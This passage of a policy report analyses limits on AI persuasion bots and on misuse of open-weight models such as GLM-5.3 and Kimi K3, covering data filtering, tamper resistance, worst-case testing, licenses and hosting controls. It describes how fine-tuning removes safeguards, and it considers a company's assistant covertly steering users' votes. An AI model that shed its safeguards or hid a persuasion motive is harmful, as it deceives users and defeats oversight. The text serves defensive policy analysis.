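Together, the two studies suggest that limits should focus on long conversations meant to change someone's mind. A campaign that builds a persuasion bot on a closed model normally sends its instructions to the model developer's servers with each conversation. A classifier could therefore check for instructions to change people's votes, which are much easier to recognize than a hidden motive. Banning all persuasion would be too crude because it would also stop charities from using AI to raise money.

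Limiting the model to short, slow replies would reduce its persuasive advantage, but would also make it worse at explaining a complicated policy to someone who asked. Checking its facts would be a better safeguard. If listeners can't spot false claims, the developer has to make the model accurate even when a customer tells it to argue one side. Labelling messages as AI-generated is a weaker safeguard, since research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labels didn't make messages less persuasive.

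A campaign can also switch to an open-weight model. In a separate test by Velez and colleagues, one conversation with the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 moved people by 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 5, a gap that could be due to chance. Restricting only closed models therefore probably won't stop a well-organized campaign from using persuasive AI. The campaign still has to get voters to talk with its bot, which may be the harder part.

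A company that secretly steered its own assistant would already have an audience. If a hidden instruction shifted votes by 1 point among 10 million voters, it would change 100,000 votes. A campaign whose bot shifted votes by 21 points would need to talk openly with about 476,000 people to do the same. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to use as a forecast, but even a weak effect can matter in a close election if the audience is large enough.

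An assistant's usage policy doesn't protect users when the company that wrote it is doing the steering. Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits that look for changes in how a chatbot answers the same prompts. Their chatbot raised a particular subject in 3.4% of conversations. At that rate, 100 ordinary test conversations would have about a 97% chance of including at least one mention. Auditors would still need to know how often an unmodified chatbot brings the subject up, and they might not know which subject to look for. A company that tried to push users left or right on many issues at once would be easier to catch.

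## Limiting misuse of models released with open weights

Anthropic or OpenAI can change an assistant's guardrails at any time, but a developer that publishes a model's weights has to make most of its safety decisions before release, because afterward it can't screen requests, close accounts or recall copies. These decisions include what to leave out of training, how hard the model should be to alter, what to test, and when and to whom to release it. After release, the developer depends mostly on licenses and on the companies that host the model to limit misuse.

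### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Anyone who has a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. It is also difficult to remove dangerous knowledge that a model has already learned (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Filtering dangerous material out of the training data avoids both problems. A model that was never trained on a subject has no hidden knowledge of it to recover, so a wrongdoer would have to teach it the subject.

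In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers filtered documents about biological threats out of the training data, trained models on the rest, and then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of it, far more than it took to defeat protections added after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training, according to Casper and colleagues, but it also removed many harmless documents.

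An Anthropic team also reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks by filtering its training data, but OpenAI researchers found filtering ineffective in the open-weight model gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues can't fully explain the difference because developers rarely publish how much they filtered. They think filtering works better for removing a whole field of science than for removing a niche topic or a tendency such as using abusive language. Several of them also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so they aren't neutral judges of the method.

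No filter catches every dangerous document. If a training set has 10 billion documents, 1 million of them dangerous, a filter that catches 99% of the dangerous ones still leaves 10,000. If it also wrongly removes 1% of the harmless ones, it discards about 100 million. It isn't clear whether larger models, which may learn more from each document, will need stricter filters.

A model trained on data filtered to remove dangerous information can still use that information if someone supplies it, for example by pasting in a scientific paper. Filtering therefore does more to stop a novice, who doesn't know which papers matter, than an expert who does. That is still valuable in biology, where much of the worry is about novices. But virologists also lose the model's help with the filtered material, and no identity check can restore what the model never learned. A developer could keep an unfiltered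 version on its own servers for approved researchers.

Filtering is less promising for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Another difficulty is that a model's hacking ability can grow after its base model is trained. Z.ai reports on the download page for one of its models, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from later training. As Z.ai scaled up that training, hacking ability "developed faster than we expected."

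This was only partly an accident. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company hadn't meant for the model to more than double its predecessor's score at building exploits. Because the model improved through practice, removing documents about hacking from its original training data might not have prevented the gain. Moonshot cut hacking data from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that may not be enough either, since someone could take the published weights and train the model in the same way.

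### Making safeguards harder to remove

Tamper-resistant training aims to make removing a safeguard almost as much work as training the model again. In one approach, the developer simulates tampering during training and adjusts the weights to make it less effective. A related method, unlearning, aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

Neither is reliable yet. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and reports that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. With very little further training, researchers have recovered the knowledge from models protected by leading methods. Tests can also mislead, because a safeguard that survives the attacks its inventors tried may fail against a different one. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic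 goal is to make that too burdensome for most people.

Making safeguards expensive to remove may not limit misuse much, because only one person has to remove them and share the result. Suppose tamper resistance raises the cost of removing a model's safeguards from $100 to $50,000. That would stop nearly everyone acting alone, but if one team pays the $50,000 and publishes the altered model, everyone else can download it for free. People have already published thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled.

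Some researchers are trying to store dangerous abilities in a separate part of the model, which the developer would leave out of the public version. Researchers have demonstrated this only in small models. Others want to encrypt the weights so that the model runs only with an authorized key, but nobody has demonstrated this at frontier scale.

Ordinary refusals and filters are still worth including in an open-weight release. They stop people who use the standard version and never look for an altered one, and they give businesses a starting point for their own protections. But businesses should retest a model after adapting it to their own work, since even training on harmless data can weaken its refusals.

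### Testing the most dangerous version

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained versions of it for biological and hacking misuse. These versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company hadn't rated as highly dangerous in either area. They also added little to what other open-weight models could do.

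Models have improved too much since then for the result to apply to new releases, but the method still makes sense. Suppose a new model refuses to help with an attack, but an altered version succeeds 30% of the time, compared with 10% for the best altered model already available. A refusal test would suggest that the new model is safe, but releasing it would triple a determined attacker's chance of success.

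Refusal tests also become more misleading as models grow. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between models with and without safeguards widens with size. They want developers to require worst-case testing before an open release and to give outside auditors full access to the weights.

They would match the amount of testing to the model's capability. A model that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below the frontier would need only a simple evaluation. They also want developers to retest a model after any major change to its training. Z.ai would have made a serious mistake if it had assumed its tests of GLM-5.2 were enough because the base model hadn't changed.

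A worst-case test can still underestimate the risk, because the developer has a few weeks and current methods, while outsiders have years and can use methods developed later. If an altered model comes close to a danger threshold, it would be prudent to assume that someone will eventually push it past that threshold.

### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights. It said it needed about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai first gave a few security partners access in controlled settings, then widened access through its own service. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety reasons for such a delay before.

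Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. It also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Of these measures, only the refusal training stays with the model when someone downloads the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or changed them.

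The company also presented the launch as helping defenders. It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the company had published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities its models had found in 269 projects. At the rate volunteers patched the flaws Anthropic reported to them in 2026, they would have fixed fewer than 50 of these in the two weeks they had.

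Z.ai announced the release of GLM-5.3's weights on August 28, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The model's download page has since shown 410,074 downloads in a month. By early October, the hacker who broke into South Korean banks had used GLM-5.3 for some of the work, though possibly through a rented service.

The delay gave Z.ai time to find problems and gave its partners a short head start, but it could only postpone misuse of the downloaded model. A pause like this would be more useful if the developer announced in advance which test results would make it keep the weights private. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether the developer is still deciding or just waiting for the release date.

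### Kimi K3's release four days after a warning

Moonshot AI had a similar choice a month earlier. It launched Kimi K3 on its own service on July 16 and promised the weights by July 27. On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI announced that, in their tests, the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* that Moonshot released the weights on July 27 as planned.

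Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on its own service for 11 days before releasing the weights, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5.3 for 14 days. The main difference is that Z.ai gave a safety reason for waiting and started with selected partners, while Moonshot kept to its schedule after a public warning.

Stronger safeguards would have done little against an attacker willing to remove them, so the model's capabilities matter more than the finding about its safeguards. The evidence on those capabilities was mixed. Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models at building exploits, which supports Moonshot's decision. But many companies have small, weakly defended networks, and UK AISI and CAISI also concluded that the model could attack such networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in.

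The institutes had run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were public, but by then the results could no longer affect the release. Giving testers a private copy of the weights beforehand would have avoided this.

### What a license can do

A license can restrain companies that can be identified and have something to lose, but not criminals. The licenses for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both focus on companies that sell access to the model. Under Kimi K3's license, quoted by Willison (2026), such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over 12 months. Almost all cloud platforms exceed that amount, according to Interconnected. Moonshot could use these agreements to require filters and monitoring, but the license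 seems mainly commercial. For instance, the cloud company Databricks prohibits customers who use Kimi models from building competing AI systems or removing Moonshot's notices.

GLM-5.3's license requires companies that sell access to the model to pass a Z.ai security review if their group's revenue exceeds $10 billion, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Everyone else can use, change and sell the model almost without restriction.

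This threshold is a poor way to prevent misuse. It covers large companies that probably already have security teams and leaves out small hosting companies, which may have nobody watching for abuse. The threshold also doesn't apply to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with a standard open-source license. By September 2, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times, nearly five times as often as the main model. A better condition would require every company that sells access to check for serious misuse, with simpler rules for the smallest.

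Tse and colleagues report that when people alter a model and upload it again, the new copies don't reliably keep the original's limits on use. European rules partly address this by treating anyone who significantly changes a general-purpose model as its new provider, with a provider's legal duties.

### What hosting companies can still control

Most people can't run the largest open-weight models at home, so they rent access from a company that can. That company can screen requests, keep records, check identities and close accounts, much as OpenAI or Anthropic can.

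Blocking attackers works only if most hosts do it. On the day Kimi K3's weights came out, seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. If only six of them had blocked attackers, the attackers could have used the seventh. A common minimum standard for hosts would make switching harder, although some hosts would operate in countries that didn't enforce it.

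It also has to be clear which company is responsible for limiting misuse. According to Microsoft's *FW GLM 5.3* page, customers can get GLM-5.3 through Microsoft's catalog, but Fireworks AI runs it, and customers' data leaves Microsoft's systems. Each company might assume the other is looking for misuse.

If all hosts copied the strictest filters of closed assistants, they would block incident responders too. Hosts should therefore test for false positives as well as misuse.

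Sites that distribute weights can also limit misuse. Hugging Face lets developers require approval before a download, and Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program* shows how Z.ai could handle partner applications this way, with a person reviewing each request. Such checks are useful before a full release. Afterward, a site can still remove altered versions advertised for crime. Hidden markers in the weights can help investigators trace an altered model to its source, but a skilled person can defeat them.

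These controls will probably weaken as compression and cheaper hardware let more people run strong models privately. Within days of GLM-5.3's release, noze counted 74,544 downloads of one set of compressed versions. Governments may have some influence over the hardware. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints. One plausible chokepoint is the advanced chips that hosting companies rent out.

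### Who should have to prove what

Supporters of tiered release want developers to widen access in steps, showing at each step that the model is safe enough for the next. Supporters of openness by default want developers to publish weights unless there is strong evidence that this would cause serious harm.

Tse and colleagues published a detailed version of tiered release in November 2026. Their framework, a joint project of Concordia AI and Z.ai, sorts models into three zones.

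| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or trains the model for misuse | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with protections from the developer and hosting platforms | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users, or offers the model only through a hosted service |
| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm, for example in hacking or biology | Suspends the release |

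A developer places a model in a zone by considering where people will use it, who might misuse it, what an altered version could do, and how well society could withstand the harm. An open-weight model should reach the yellow or red zone at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer can't intervene after release.

The framework leaves the hardest decision open because it relies on overall judgment instead of fixed tests, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Its example of staged release is GLM-5.3, but it says only that Z.ai published the weights after completing its evaluations and preparations, not what results would have led it to withhold them. Z.ai helped write the framework, so an outside assessment of the decision to release the weights would be more convincing.

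When developers consider how well society can withstand harm from an open-weight model, they should include the countries least able to cope, not just their home market, because people in any country can download the model. A model capable of hacking might be tolerable in countries where companies install updates within days and still do great damage elsewhere.

One argument for openness by default is that it lets outside researchers check a developer's claims, hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, and people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. AISI uses open weights for some of its own safety research. Open release also keeps a few companies from deciding who gets advanced AI. Z.ai made this argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have strong defensive tools too.

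Supporters of openness can also point out that no test can prove a model safe. A rule that required proof would amount to a ban, and users would turn to developers in countries without the rule. They argue that if a new model adds little to what people can already download, withholding it prevents little harm and deprives users of substantial benefits.

Waiting for strong evidence is a problem because open release makes that evidence hard to collect. Britain's NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks that began in September, just after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Nobody can say how much the model contributed, because no company sees what people do with private copies. The clearest documented harm involves images. Altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues, and no developer can recall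 them.

Three days after GLM-5.3 launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits if people share his concern. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may be smaller than people fear, because Kimi K3 failed to take full control of any target in the Chrome tests. That result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored much higher than Kimi K3 at building exploits.

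Tse and colleagues apply their framework only to models near the frontier in a dangerous area, so most open-weight releases wouldn't face extra restrictions, and the two sides disagree about fewer models than it might seem. For the rest, the best rule probably depends on the kind of harm. In hacking, releasing weights by default is reasonable once developers have seen how attackers use closed models of the same ability and defenders have had time to prepare. In biology, requiring the developer to show that an altered version adds little risk makes more sense.

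### What the US and Chinese governments were doing

*Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that Kimi K3's release set off a debate in the United States about banning Chinese open-weight models. By mid-October, the government hadn't imposed a general ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response of procurement bans, support for American open-weight models, and technical measures by companies to stop distillation.

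The government has also been lenient with American open-weight models. On August 4, the White House showed AI companies a plan for testing advanced models before release that exempted open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that the voluntary tests would cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, but that open-weight models might have to undergo them later if their abilities jumped. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the plan was still unpublished in October, so it was unclear exactly which models it covered.

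China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the latest version of its AI safety governance framework in September 2026, after the releases of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and their security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. These measures could lead careful users to take more precautions, but they wouldn't stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model or a criminal from using it.

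The American exemption is defensible as long as open-weight models stay months behind closed ones, because officials will usually have tested a closed model with similar abilities first. But it would be hard to defend if an American open-weight model came close to the frontier in hacking or biology, since nobody could reverse the release.
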